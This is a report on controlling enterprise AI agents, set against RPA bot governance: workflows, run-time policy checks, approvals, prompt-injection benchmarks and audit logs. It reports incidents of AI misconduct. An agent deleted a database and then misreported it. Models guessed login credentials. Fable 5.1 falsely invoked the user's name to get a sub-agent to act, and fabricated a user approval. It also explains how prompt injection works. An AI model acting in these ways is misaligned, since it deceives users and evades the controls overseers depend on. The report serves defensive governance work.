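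Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their own software to run their agents, so most had not taken the idea of fixed workflows from an RPA vendor. Governance was not their main motive either. When Pan and colleagues asked about development priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, which includes reliability, and 3% put governance first. Developers apparently chose fixed workflows because their agents worked better that way.

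The study has several weaknesses as a guide to what companies should do. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. They offer their results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Because they studied systems that had reached users, they cannot tell whether failed projects used fixed workflows less often. Models have improved considerably since the fieldwork ended in November 2025, and some teams may have given their agents more autonomy. Finally, a step count measures how often a person intervenes, not how much harm an agent can do in between, such as making an irreversible payment on its third step.

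Ali and colleagues also saw mostly workflows, though they give no count, and they argue that a company should look for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. In their comparison of agent platforms, panels scored each platform on nine capabilities that should have varied independently, such as memory and support for technical standards. The scores rose and fell together so closely that the researchers suspect the panels mostly recorded an overall impression. Buyers may therefore learn little about a platform's controls from even a good vendor demonstration of controlled agency.

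A company that wants to give agents as little autonomy as possible still has to decide which steps need some. Li and Ye (2026), in *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, propose a way to do this for IT operations in financial services. They split each activity into small tasks and score every task on five dimensions, with extra weight on compliance. The scores place each task in one of four levels, from work an agent can do alone to work that should stay with people. A task with the highest compliance score cannot be in either of the two most autonomous levels, however easy it is. One activity, "software architecture design", broke down into seven tasks that covered all four levels, from compiling a document to making the decisions.

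In a pilot, agents completed 95% of tasks without help at the first level, about 70% at the second and about 40% at the third. This suggests the scores separate easy tasks from hard ones, at least in the setting Li and Ye designed them for. They also cite 2025 work by Kaltenpoth and colleagues, in which combining agents with process rules cut failure rates from 16% to 1%.

### Automations that a model writes once

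In a stricter version of this view, the model works only before release. It writes or records the automation, a person reviews and tests it, and the orchestrator then runs it as an ordinary script. Controls on code, testing and release work as before, because they do not depend on who wrote the script.

In *AutoRPA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) automate the writing of the code. An agent first works through an example of the task. A second model replaces each click at a fixed position with a description of the element clicked, much as a selector does, and a third writes a Python function with conditions and loops. The system runs the function on the examples so far. If it fails, the agent takes over, usually from the point of failure, and the third model uses the agent's solution to repair the code.

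The researchers tested the method on 116 types of task in Android apps, using OpenAI's GPT-5. The scripts alone succeeded in 70.7% of tests, compared with 74.1% for an agent that worked through every task from scratch. The scripts used about 4% as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, as the agent did. When the system could fall back on the agent for task types without a fully verified script, success rose to 75.9%.

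These scripts differ from ordinary ones because the code can call a model to read something on the screen or choose between similar buttons, and a model fills in the function's inputs from the user's request. The system accepts a function once it completes the examples, without human review, so a company that wants a review has to add one. Chen and colleagues also admit that the writer sometimes produces unnecessarily complicated code, which would slow the reviewer down. If scripts become much cheaper to produce, companies that lost track of their bots could lose track of many more.

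In *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce research project, the user demonstrates a task once while the system records each action and the screen before it. A language model then describes the steps and marks the values that will change between runs. The resulting template runs without a large model. Small programs on the user's computer look for each button by its appearance and, if that is unclear, by what surrounds it.

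To do this, GPA guesses a position $(x, y)$ for the button, along with factors $s_x$ and $s_y$ for how much the screen has stretched or shrunk. If a neighbouring item $i$ lay at a distance $(r_{ix}, r_{iy})$ from the button in the recording, it should now be at

$$\hat{c}_i = (x + s_x r_{ix},\; y + s_y r_{iy})$$

If "Cancel" was 120 pixels to the left of "Save" and the window is now half as wide, GPA may predict that it is 60 pixels to the left. It tries many guesses and compares the predicted positions with the actual screen. To calculate its confidence, it multiplies a score for how well the best guess fits the screen by a score for how closely the guesses agree. It clicks only if that confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it waits a second and checks again, and after several attempts it reports a failure. The original invoice bot behaved similarly when a form changed.

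In a pilot with 16 office tasks, GPA succeeded every time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, working as an agent from a written version of the same demonstration, succeeded in 89% of runs. GPA averaged 34 seconds and Gemini 329. Gemini's success rate fell from 93% on shorter tasks to 88% on longer ones, which averaged 27 steps. Small errors add up over that many steps, so an agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right and never recovers from a mistake would finish a 27-step task about 87% of the time ($0.995^{27} \approx 0.87$). However, the pilot was small, and the researchers were testing their own system on tasks that someone had just demonstrated, which is where replay should do best.

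An accountant could record one invoice this way. The model would mark the supplier number, amount and due date as values that change, and a reviewer could read the whole list of steps before release. But GPA cannot reason about what is on the screen. Zhao and colleagues give the example of picking a date in a calendar, where the right clicks depend on which month is showing, so the replay works only for the recorded date. If the accounting system uses such a calendar for due dates, a test with the recorded invoice would pass, but the next invoice could fail or get the wrong date. The path tests that Eulerich and colleagues recommend for bots should catch this if someone runs them on more than one invoice.

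Some systems turn a recorded demonstration into a script, while others use it to guide a live agent. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) turns the demonstration into a reusable workflow and validates it. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives the agent a summary of the subtasks without the recorded clicks, so the agent has to work from the current screen and can adapt when it changes. Companies should ask which of the two a product does, because only a script has a list of steps to approve.

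### What the workflow leaves uncovered

The designs in this section all combine models with deterministic software, but they leave different amounts for a reviewer to see beforehand.

| Design | Who sets the order of steps | What a reviewer can read beforehand | Tuesday's invoice with no bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script written by a model | A model, before release | Every step | Stops, or goes to a person |
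| Workflow with an agent in one step | A developer, except inside that step | The order of steps and the agent's tools | The agent searches, a person confirms, the bot pays |
| Agent with workflows as tools | The agent, during the run | Each tool, but not the order of calls | The agent chooses whether to search, ask or try to pay |

When an agent calls deterministic bots as tools, the old controls cover the bots but not the agent's choice of which to call. Testers can check every path through one tool that schedules payments and another that confirms bank details, but the agent can still schedule a payment without confirming the details. A developer can prevent this by putting the confirmation inside the payment tool. Any check that must always happen belongs in the deterministic code, because the agent may not always follow a rule in its instructions.

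Human approval has a similar gap. Weber notes that workflows may have checkpoints where people inspect intermediate results, but results outside them go uninspected. If an agent relies on a forged letter and reports that the supplier has confirmed its bank details, approval based only on that report adds very little. The checkpoint has to show the letter too, and preferably require a call to a phone number already on file.

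The confinement also disappears if the agent has a general-purpose tool alongside the narrow ones. For example, an agent with a browser and a login can reach the accounting system without using the payment tool. UiPath itself sells agents that can operate whole applications, so buying its platform doesn't determine how confined an agent will be.

Fixed workflows give up some of the flexibility that made agents attractive. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath bot with an Anthropic agent that operates ordinary screens, on data entry, monitoring and document extraction. The bot was faster and more reliable on stable, repetitive work. The agent coped better with changing screens and was much quicker to develop. A company that builds a bot for every action keeps the bot's reliability but still bears much of its development cost, and someone still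 has to anticipate every path through the process.

How much a company loses by keeping agents inside fixed workflows depends on the work. A company with thousands of similar invoices loses little by sending the unusual ones to a person. In a dispute with a supplier over a half-delivered order, the sensible next step depends on the supplier's last reply, and a workflow with a route for every reply would be very hard to write. Such cases will go either to people, as they did with bots, or to an agent with more freedom than this view recommends.

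Wrong values are a harder problem, because a tested tool will process them without error. If the payment tool accepts an account number, the agent can pass it the number from the forged letter. The bot enters that number correctly, and the orchestrator records a successful run. Ali and colleagues propose measuring action correctness, the share of an agent's changes to other systems that were both necessary and correctly specified.

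A better tool would accept only an invoice reference and look up the account, amount and due date in the approved records. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice, but it could not send money to an account outside those records. A reviewer no longer has to trust the model to supply any value that the tool looks up.

Some values can't come from a record, because the company uses the agent to work them out. An agent might read the description on an invoice and decide whether the cost is a repair or new equipment. Both codes are valid, so the tool will accept either. If the agent codes a repair as equipment, the company will overstate its profit for the year, even though every automated step after the agent's decision works as designed.

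## The view that agents need controls applied while they run

Someone who approves the invoice agent approves its instructions, tools and test results, but the agent decides what to do about a missing account number while it runs. Supporters of a third view therefore want the main control applied when the agent attempts an action. They would keep inventories and tests, but they don't expect either to predict an agent's behaviour. Most of them work for firms that sell advice, research or software for governing agents.

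### The case against relying on approval before launch

The audit and consulting firm PwC argues that companies built their controls on the assumption that people performed actions, systems enforced rules and auditors reviewed logs. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) illustrate this with an unnamed technology company that ran agents in four systems. An agent in its sales software prepared quotes and closed deals. Each closed deal prompted a second agent to record the revenue, a third to buy outside services for the contract and a fourth to update the salesperson's commission. A security team had approved each agent's permissions, and no agent held conflicting access.

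The agents recorded revenue and raised commissions before the full cost of the outside services was visible. In 87 cases the company paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. No exception report caught the problem, which went unnoticed for nine months until a manual analysis of margins revealed it.

The example is a good argument against approving each automation separately, but a weaker one for treating agents as a special case. Four bots that triggered each other in the same order could have lost the same money, and the assumption that people perform the actions was already false for bots. Checking each action would not have helped much, because every action was authorised. The company needed a rule that compared the commission with the margin after all costs. PwC's remedies reflect this by including a shared identifier that follows a transaction through every system and a test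 for conflicting duties across the whole chain of agents.

The management consultancy Bain argues that documents and meetings, which most companies use to govern generative AI, cannot keep up with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. It wants the rules built into the "control plane", the layer of the agent platform that decides in real time what an agent may do. The platform would cap an agent's spending, its running time and the number of tools it can call in a row, and would block certain actions outright. Rules written as code apply every time, without anyone having to remember to consult a policy document.

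Bain also wants companies to check what happened in the systems an agent touched, rather than rely on the agent's own report. For the invoice agent, this means looking for the payment in the accounting system instead of accepting a message that the supplier has been paid. In 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, then wrongly reported to the developer that the deletion was irreversible.

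Forrester reached a similar position a year after its analyst Le Clair had credited RPA platforms with a decade of governance experience. *Forrester launches AEGIS to help CISOs secure agentic AI systems* (Knowles, 2025) describes a framework for security chiefs that covers governance, identity, data, application security, threat management and network design. According to Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework*, one-off audits and static policies cannot manage systems that reason and act independently. If an agent starts requesting access outside business hours, for example, rules written as code could pause it, raise an alert or ask a person to decide. Forrester also recommends "least agency", which limits the decisions an agent may take as well as the systems it can reach. But AEGIS still calls for stored credentials, named owners and audit trails, which a well-run bot programme already has.

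Deloitte would keep approval before release but make it faster. Its *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* argues that manual risk assessment will hold up any bank that wants thousands of agents. It proposes a structured record for each agent, called the "Specification", covering its purpose, data, risks, controls and approvals. Other agents, called Risk Agents, read the Specification and decide most cases, while people judge the riskiest ones and remain accountable for the rest. The release software then checks for approval and sets up the agent's logging and access limits.

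This would remove a queue and put some run-time controls in place without extra work. But the Risk Agents assess the agent as described, so their decision has the same limit as a human approval. A complete Specification for the invoice agent could list its access to e-mail without indicating that the agent will later find a forged letter there.

### From a proposed action to a decision

A run-time control sits between the model's request for a tool call and the software that carries it out.

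Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier €48,000 and gives an account number. A component outside the model intercepts the request and holds it. The component collects the facts that the policy needs, such as the approved invoice, the supplier's record and the agent's earlier calls. It compares the request with the policy and reaches one of three decisions. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a system for running agents, makes the decision $d$ a function of four inputs. In simplified notation:

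$$d = D(t, a, \sigma, p), \quad d \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{refuse}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $\sigma$ the state of the run and $p$ the policy. The system combines rules from several sources and applies some prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot override those prohibitions.

The company might allow a payment if the invoice is approved and the account matches the supplier's record, and ask a person about anything over €10,000. The €48,000 payment would then wait for someone in accounts. If the account number came from the forged letter, it would not match the record, and the component would refuse the payment whatever the amount.

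Some systems use a model to collect facts but not to decide whether a call may go ahead. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model can label where a value in a request came from, and fixed rules then make the decision. The model might label an account number as coming from an e-mail, and a rule could forbid paying any account from that source. This makes it harder for the wording of a forged message to get a payment approved, although the model could still get the label wrong.

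*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes designs in which the agent itself asks for a policy check, and so can skip it, from designs in which no call can reach a tool without passing the check. It also points out that prompts make forbidden actions less likely but cannot stop one that the agent proposes. Both points matter when a company compares products.

The paper also argues that if a rule depends on an agent's earlier steps, a company can enforce it only while the agent runs. For example, an agent that cannot pay more than €10,000 without approval might split an invoice into five payments of €9,600. A rule applied to each request separately would allow all five. The component that checks requests therefore has to track what the agent has already paid on that invoice. With a bot, a reviewer could have ruled out split payments by reading the script.

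*Sapien* (2026) uses an agent's ability to carry on after a refusal. It shows the agent the active policy so that the agent can plan around the rules or return to its original task after a malicious message has misled it. Forrester considers the same behaviour dangerous because agents that meet an obstacle look for another way to reach their goal. If the payment tool rejects an account number, the agent might try to change the supplier's record first. Every tool that could lead to the same result therefore needs a matching rule.

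### What IBM measured

IBM researchers built a set of run-time policies into CUGA, the company's open-source agent. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five points at which a policy can intervene:

- **Intent Guard** stops a forbidden request before the agent starts work.
- **Playbook** adds step-by-step instructions to the model's prompt.
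- **Tool Guide** adds advice to the descriptions of the tools.
- **Tool Approval** scans the code that the agent has written for calls to sensitive tools, and pauses the run until a person agrees.
- **Output Formatter** shapes the final answer.

In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard stops the run. The researchers then suppose that an attacker rewords a harmful request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval holds the call for a person to review. The second check works better here because it examines the action the agent is about to take, while the first has to recognise a harmful request however it is worded. A company can configure Tool Approval to approve calls automatically, which would remove this protection.

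The researchers tested the system on 27 customer-service tasks in health insurance, called OAK, and 26 back-office tasks, called BPO.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without policies | With policies | Tokens without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26,200 | 40,000 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28,200 | 44,000 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44,000 | 85,000 |
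| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million | 6.6 million |
| | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million | 8.8 million |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million | 9.0 million |

Shlomov and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B on the BPO tasks with no policies, two policies and five, and its average score rose from 46.2% to 71.8% and then 78.2%. These gains are large, but they are weak evidence of blocked harm, because all five policies (four Playbooks and a Tool Guide) work by giving the model better instructions. One had the agent calculate an average when a user asks how many candidates a job usually attracts. The agent had been giving the total of 2,913 instead of about 73 per vacancy.

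The researchers wrote each policy to correct a pattern of failure on these tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar work could be smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest scores without policies and gained the least on both tests, which suggests that better models need less of this help. Five BPO tasks failed in every run even with all the policies. In one, the agent had behaved correctly but the grading model was wrong.

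*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers more direct evidence for checks outside the model. It tests small pieces of Python code that compare each of an agent's tool calls with the data already in the system before the call runs. On the paper's benchmark, these checks improved safety and the share of tasks completed. An agent that makes a forbidden change may be unable to finish the job, so blocking the change gives it a chance to recover. Restricting an agent may therefore improve its work, at least where a bad entry is hard to undo.

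### Checkable facts and confidence scores

A limit on the size of a payment depends on an amount that anyone can look up. The guardrails UiPath introduced in late 2025 can instead depend on a confidence score. UiPath's *Governance and security for the agentic enterprise* gives the example of a finance team that allows no payment without "a 95% confidence score or a secondary approval". UiPath's marketing describes this as rule-based consistency, but while the 95% threshold is fixed, the score compared with it is an estimate.

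A 95% score is useful only if payments with that score are correct about 95% of the time. For automated reconciliation, COSO advises companies to validate the threshold first. Even if the score is perfectly accurate, about one in 20 of the payments that only just pass will be wrong. UiPath's example also doesn't specify what the score measures, which matters because the invoice agent could be 99% sure that it has read the account number correctly, and be right, even though the letter is forged.

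A rule that compares the account number with the supplier's record avoids this problem. Someone can test the rule before release, and an auditor can repeat the comparison a year later. The rule is only as reliable as the record, though, and it has to look up the amount and account on its own.

Scores are more useful when no record contains the answer, as when the agent must decide whether an invoice is for a repair or new equipment. Sending low-confidence cases to an accountant is a reasonable way to catch some mistakes. The example policies in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) split the work in a similar way. A hard rule sends payments above a threshold to a person, while a model helps assess attempts to write files outside approved folders. *Think Before You Act* (2026) applies both kinds of check to the same action, with a probability threshold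 for a model's verdict and program code to verify the facts.

### Agents that supervise agents

The advisory firm Gartner expects companies to hand much of the supervision to other AI systems, which it calls guardian agents. Gartner (2025) divides these into reviewers, which check what an AI system has produced; monitors, which track its actions for a person or another system to follow up; and protectors, which change or block actions while the agent runs. Only protectors are run-time controls in the full sense. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. Its analyst Avivah Litan argued that people cannot keep up with the errors and malicious activity in systems of many fast-moving agents.

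The Hacker News (2026) reports that Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents on 25 February 2026. DTEX's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, quotes the guide's view that agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". The guide also advises companies to guard the guardian agents themselves.

That advice points to the idea's main weakness, which is that a guardian built on a language model can misread a document as easily as the agent it supervises. If both read the forged letter and neither checks the supplier's record, the guardian adds little protection. But Gartner's definition allows for deterministic checks alongside AI, and a guardian that relies on them for payments would be much closer to the component that compares account numbers. A model is more useful for catching problems that are hard to define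 in advance, such as an agent drifting from its task.

### Singapore's framework and human approval

Singapore published the most detailed official guidance on these questions. Its digital ministry announced the framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is guidance rather than law, and it asks organisations to limit the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

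IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval and run-time control as parts of one system. It recommends testing before launch, gradual release and continuous monitoring. Safeguards configured in advance may not catch every risk, so IMDA also recommends controls while the agent runs, such as a limit on how often it can call a tool. In the May version, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the system to instructions in a prompt for riskier actions, and would use models for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. Its suggested limits include allow lists.

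Organisations should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its job. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the approver is unreachable, the system should block the action.

These rules create work for the approvers. If a company processes 20,000 invoices a month and 5% need approval, they have to review about 50 every working day, which takes about four hours at five minutes each. An approver who has agreed to the last 300 requests may well not read the next one properly. IMDA warns of this, and Forrester's *Introducing AEGIS* lists "decision fatigue" among the problems that agents bring.

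The May version suggests watching how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and quick answers may mean people are approving without looking, or that the agent is good at its job. A company could tell these apart by occasionally inserting a request that a careful approver should reject.

Asking for fewer approvals may work better. Tencent's coding assistant lets engineers approve file edits for a whole session and reads files without asking. Singapore's government technology agency lets developers run some commands in an isolated environment without repeated approval. Both examples come from IMDA's case studies, which describe how organizations designed their controls but don't show how many errors they prevented.

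### Supervising agents like staff

Some proposals treat an agent like a new employee. Companies give an employee a role, a spending limit and a manager, and check some of the work rather than approve every step. Bain recommends that each agent have its own identity, credentials and job description, with time-limited permissions and a person who answers for what it does.

IMDA concentrates on delegation. It says an agent should not receive more authority than the person delegating to it, and the organisation should record the delegation. Forrester adds that an agent working across several systems should not collect administrator rights along the way. In one of IMDA's case studies, from the data privacy company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer,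 and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

Dayos, which sells office automation software, combines sampled checks with case-by-case approval. The company scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer looks at a sample of these requests every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

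Sampling makes sense for password resets because Dayos can reverse a mistake, but it would be a poor main control for payments. If 20 of 20,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them ($1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$). With a bot, reviewers can often trace one bad entry to a faulty branch in the script and then find every other invoice that took that branch. An agent's mistakes may have less in common, so finding one may not help reviewers find the others.

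Agents differ from staff in other ways too. Forrester points out that an employee who meets resistance will try a few options, then ask for help or give up, while an agent may keep going. A manager's warning doesn't deter an agent as it might a person. Agents also act quickly, and Bain itself concedes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day. The useful parts of the employee model are the ones software can enforce, such as a spending limit and a named person responsible for every permission.

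### What practitioners want and what companies have

Interviews with practitioners show some demand for these controls. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, spoke to 22 people who work on business processes and automation. They asked for clear rules, audit logs and adjustable autonomy. They wanted agents to be free to do low-risk work, such as preparing data, while people made the critical decisions. One interviewee would not let an agent change source systems or install applications by itself. Another thought an agent that replaces a full-time employee should have the same framework as the employee.

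None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with agentic AI, and only ten knew the term. Two of the researchers work for SAP, which sells business software that includes agents. The interviews are good evidence of what people who know bots expected from agents, but not of which controls work. Vu and colleagues leave the question of how governance of agents should differ from that of RPA to future research.

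Vendors and consultants often quote Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In the same survey, 74% expected their company to use agents at least moderately within two years.

The gap is smaller than these two numbers suggest. When Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, only 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately, so many of those without a mature governance model probably had little to govern. Respondents also rated their own maturity, and Deloitte sells services to improve it. The survey does support a narrower worry, that companies planned to expand their use of agents faster than most had prepared for. It doesn't show how many had controls that act during a run.

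### Rules that nobody wrote

A run-time control can enforce only the rules it has. The technology company PwC described had no rule about commissions and margins, so even the fastest policy engine would have let all 87 payments through. It is harder to write adequate rules for agents because they can reach a bad result in a way nobody considered.

Rules can also be too strict. Sapien's researchers acknowledge that a generated policy can be imperfect and block some legitimate ways of doing a task. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on record will stop a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks. If the company adds an exception for confirmed changes, it has to define what counts as confirmation, and a forger will try to meet that definition.

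IMDA proposes refusing unfamiliar actions by default until the organisation has a policy for them. This is safer than allowing them, but each refusal either stops useful work or sends another request to a person. An organisation with incomplete rules therefore has to accept more harmful actions, more interrupted work or more fatigue among approvers. It can ease this trade-off by giving the agent fewer tools, as UiPath's controlled agency does, because fewer possible actions need fewer rules.

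### What bots already had

Many of these proposals would be familiar to a bot team. UiPath says its agents inherit access controls from the same framework that governs people and robots. Two of PwC's five practices, an inventory and change management for the software that coordinates agents, have counterparts among the fourteen requirements for bots. Administrators can already turn on UiPath's list of forbidden applications, which can stop a bot while it runs.

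Run-time monitoring also predates language-model agents, although the US General Services Administration never built the system its bot policy called for. Companies that struggled to monitor bots will not find agents easier to monitor, because agents' normal behaviour varies more.

The larger change is that agents depend more on the run-time check. If a company put a payment check in front of its invoice bot, the check would seldom block anything, because the bot only copies an approved invoice into fixed fields, and the script and its tests provide most of the protection. For an agent, the same check may be the only thing that stops a forged letter from triggering a payment. A company that leaves the check off, as it safely could with the bot, loses its main protection.

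## Can an agent's instructions be reviewed like a script?

The reviewer can read every step and branch in the invoice bot's script. If the developer left something out, the bot doesn't do it.

The reviewer of the invoice agent reads plain-English instructions to get approved invoices paid on time, pay no invoice twice and ask accounts if something looks wrong. Descriptions of the agent's tools follow. The instructions don't cover missing bank details, which were the problem with Tuesday's invoice. That omission doesn't rule out any response, so the agent may go looking for the details.

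Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 report on safety tests of these models, describes a test in which models working through ordinary screens met a login page without having a user name or password. All of Anthropic's models tried to guess the login details in every run. Some exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded such guessing, and the behaviour spread to other computer tasks. Anthropic has removed those exercises from future training. A reviewer would not have found this behaviour in a prompt or a list of tools, because it came from training.

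### What makes up an agent's instructions

An agent's effective instructions are everything that affects its choice of the next action. The company writes only some of them.

| Part | Who writes it for the invoice agent | What a reviewer can see before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The company | All of it |
| Tool definitions and permissions | The company and its software vendors | All of them |
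| Model | The supplier, through training | Its name, version and test results |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, suppliers and strangers who send e-mail | Where they come from, but not what future ones will contain |
| Memory of earlier work | Mostly the agent | How the system stores it |
| Input of the moment | Suppliers and the purchasing system | Past examples |

The model matters most and is the hardest to review. It calculates the next step from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Engineers can copy the weights of an open model, but nobody can read them as rules such as "if the bank details are missing, ask accounts".

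The same prompt can also produce different behaviour in different models. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes a few ways the model behaves differently from earlier ones, and has separate sections on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models. An approval therefore covers a prompt together with a particular model version.

The named model may not answer every request, either. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving dangerous work in hacking or biology, Anthropic can pass it from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In one set of coding tests, older models answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Invoices should trigger the filter far less often than tests built around attacks on software, but an auditor still needs a log of which model answered each call.

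Agents also write some of their own instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the system has it summarise the earlier work and continue from the summary. The software developer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI report on models in training that wrote instructions to themselves in these summaries. He calls these instructions self-generated prompt injections.

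An agent can also instruct other agents. In one case at Anthropic, a second agent declined to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted, although the user had typed only "post". A separate control blocked the command. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But a review before launch could not have covered this instruction, because the agent wrote it after launch.

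### Why restricting access to the code protects less

A bot's instructions are separate from its data. If a supplier types a sentence into an invoice description, the bot at most copies it into a field and never runs it as a step in the script. Restricting access to the code (requirement 2.1) therefore protects the bot.

A language model receives both the company's prompt and the supplier's e-mail as text. Training teaches models to give the prompt more authority, but doesn't guarantee that they will. An agent may therefore follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail or web page as if it came from the user, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic considers any agent exposed to this attack if it can both read private data and act for the user, as the invoice agent can.

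Anthropic reports how often such attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in several settings. "Without safeguards" means without the extra protections against prompt injection. The protections in the last column check material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second check blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
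|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating ordinary screens | 200 on each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 10 on each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

Two qualifications make the coding figures less alarming than they look. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, which a real attacker could rarely do. The stronger attacker succeeded only when the older model answered in place of Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

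The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with the broadest backing, working with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark's 37 scenarios include attacks that aim to cause unintended payments. According to Anthropic, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. When the model was operating screens, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases with 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison and benefits from it, although Gray Swan ran the tests.

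These rates have fallen quickly, though not with every release. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through ordinary screens succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It also noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines.

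A low success rate can still be a problem for a company that receives a lot of mail. If each of 1,000 hostile e-mails had a 0.1% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$). Most forgers would probably succeed less often, because Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on many models, but even one success could be expensive.

These tests do not cover the forged letter, which contains a false account number but no hidden instruction. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch it, and an agent that resisted every prompt injection could still pay the forger.

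For an agent, the counterpart of requirement 2.1 is a list of everyone who can supply text that it reads. Six employees might be able to edit the supplier records, while anyone with the address can email the company inbox. A company can shorten the list by removing the agent's access to the inbox, but then the agent loses one of its ways to help with Tuesday's invoice. Microsoft warns customers that unexpected content on the screen can lead its computer-use tool to take unintended actions. It recommends running the tool in trusted, isolated environments and does not intend it for financial transactions.

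### Retracing and reproducing a run

Reviewers who can't predict an agent's steps can check them afterwards, but they need a log of every document the agent read, every tool call with its details and result, and the model that made each decision. For Tuesday's invoice, such a log might record that the agent searched the company's e-mail, opened the forged letter, copied the account number and scheduled the payment, so an accountant could find the letter in minutes.

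The software that carries out the tool calls should write this log, because an agent's own account is less reliable. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, a system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of that approval that the user had never written. An auditor who looked only at the approval record would have seen nothing wrong. Models' reports on their work have improved, though. The agency Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

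A good log lets auditors retrace a run, but Eulerich and colleagues' guidance for COSO also calls for them to be able to reproduce what a bot did. When a bot's behavior is reproducible, one test can support a conclusion about a whole year. If the invoice bot handles one ordinary invoice correctly in a test, and nobody changes the script or the accounting system during the year, it should handle every other ordinary invoice that year in the same way.

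An auditor can reproduce an agent's run by playing back the model's saved replies or by giving the live agent the same invoice again. Playback confirms that the logged decisions lead to the recorded payment, but the model makes no new decision, so the auditor learns nothing about how the agent would handle other invoices. A live rerun might not match the first run. Microsoft acknowledges that small visual or timing changes may lead its computer-use tool to a different result on the same task.

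The auditor could repeat the live run 100 times and count how often the agent pays the right account. Even if it does so every time, it might still go wrong in up to about 3% of runs, because an agent with that error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). This estimate is useful but covers only one invoice, whereas the bot's test covered all the ordinary ones. Repeating the run also requires the company to have kept the model version, the documents and the state of the accounting system from the day of the original run.

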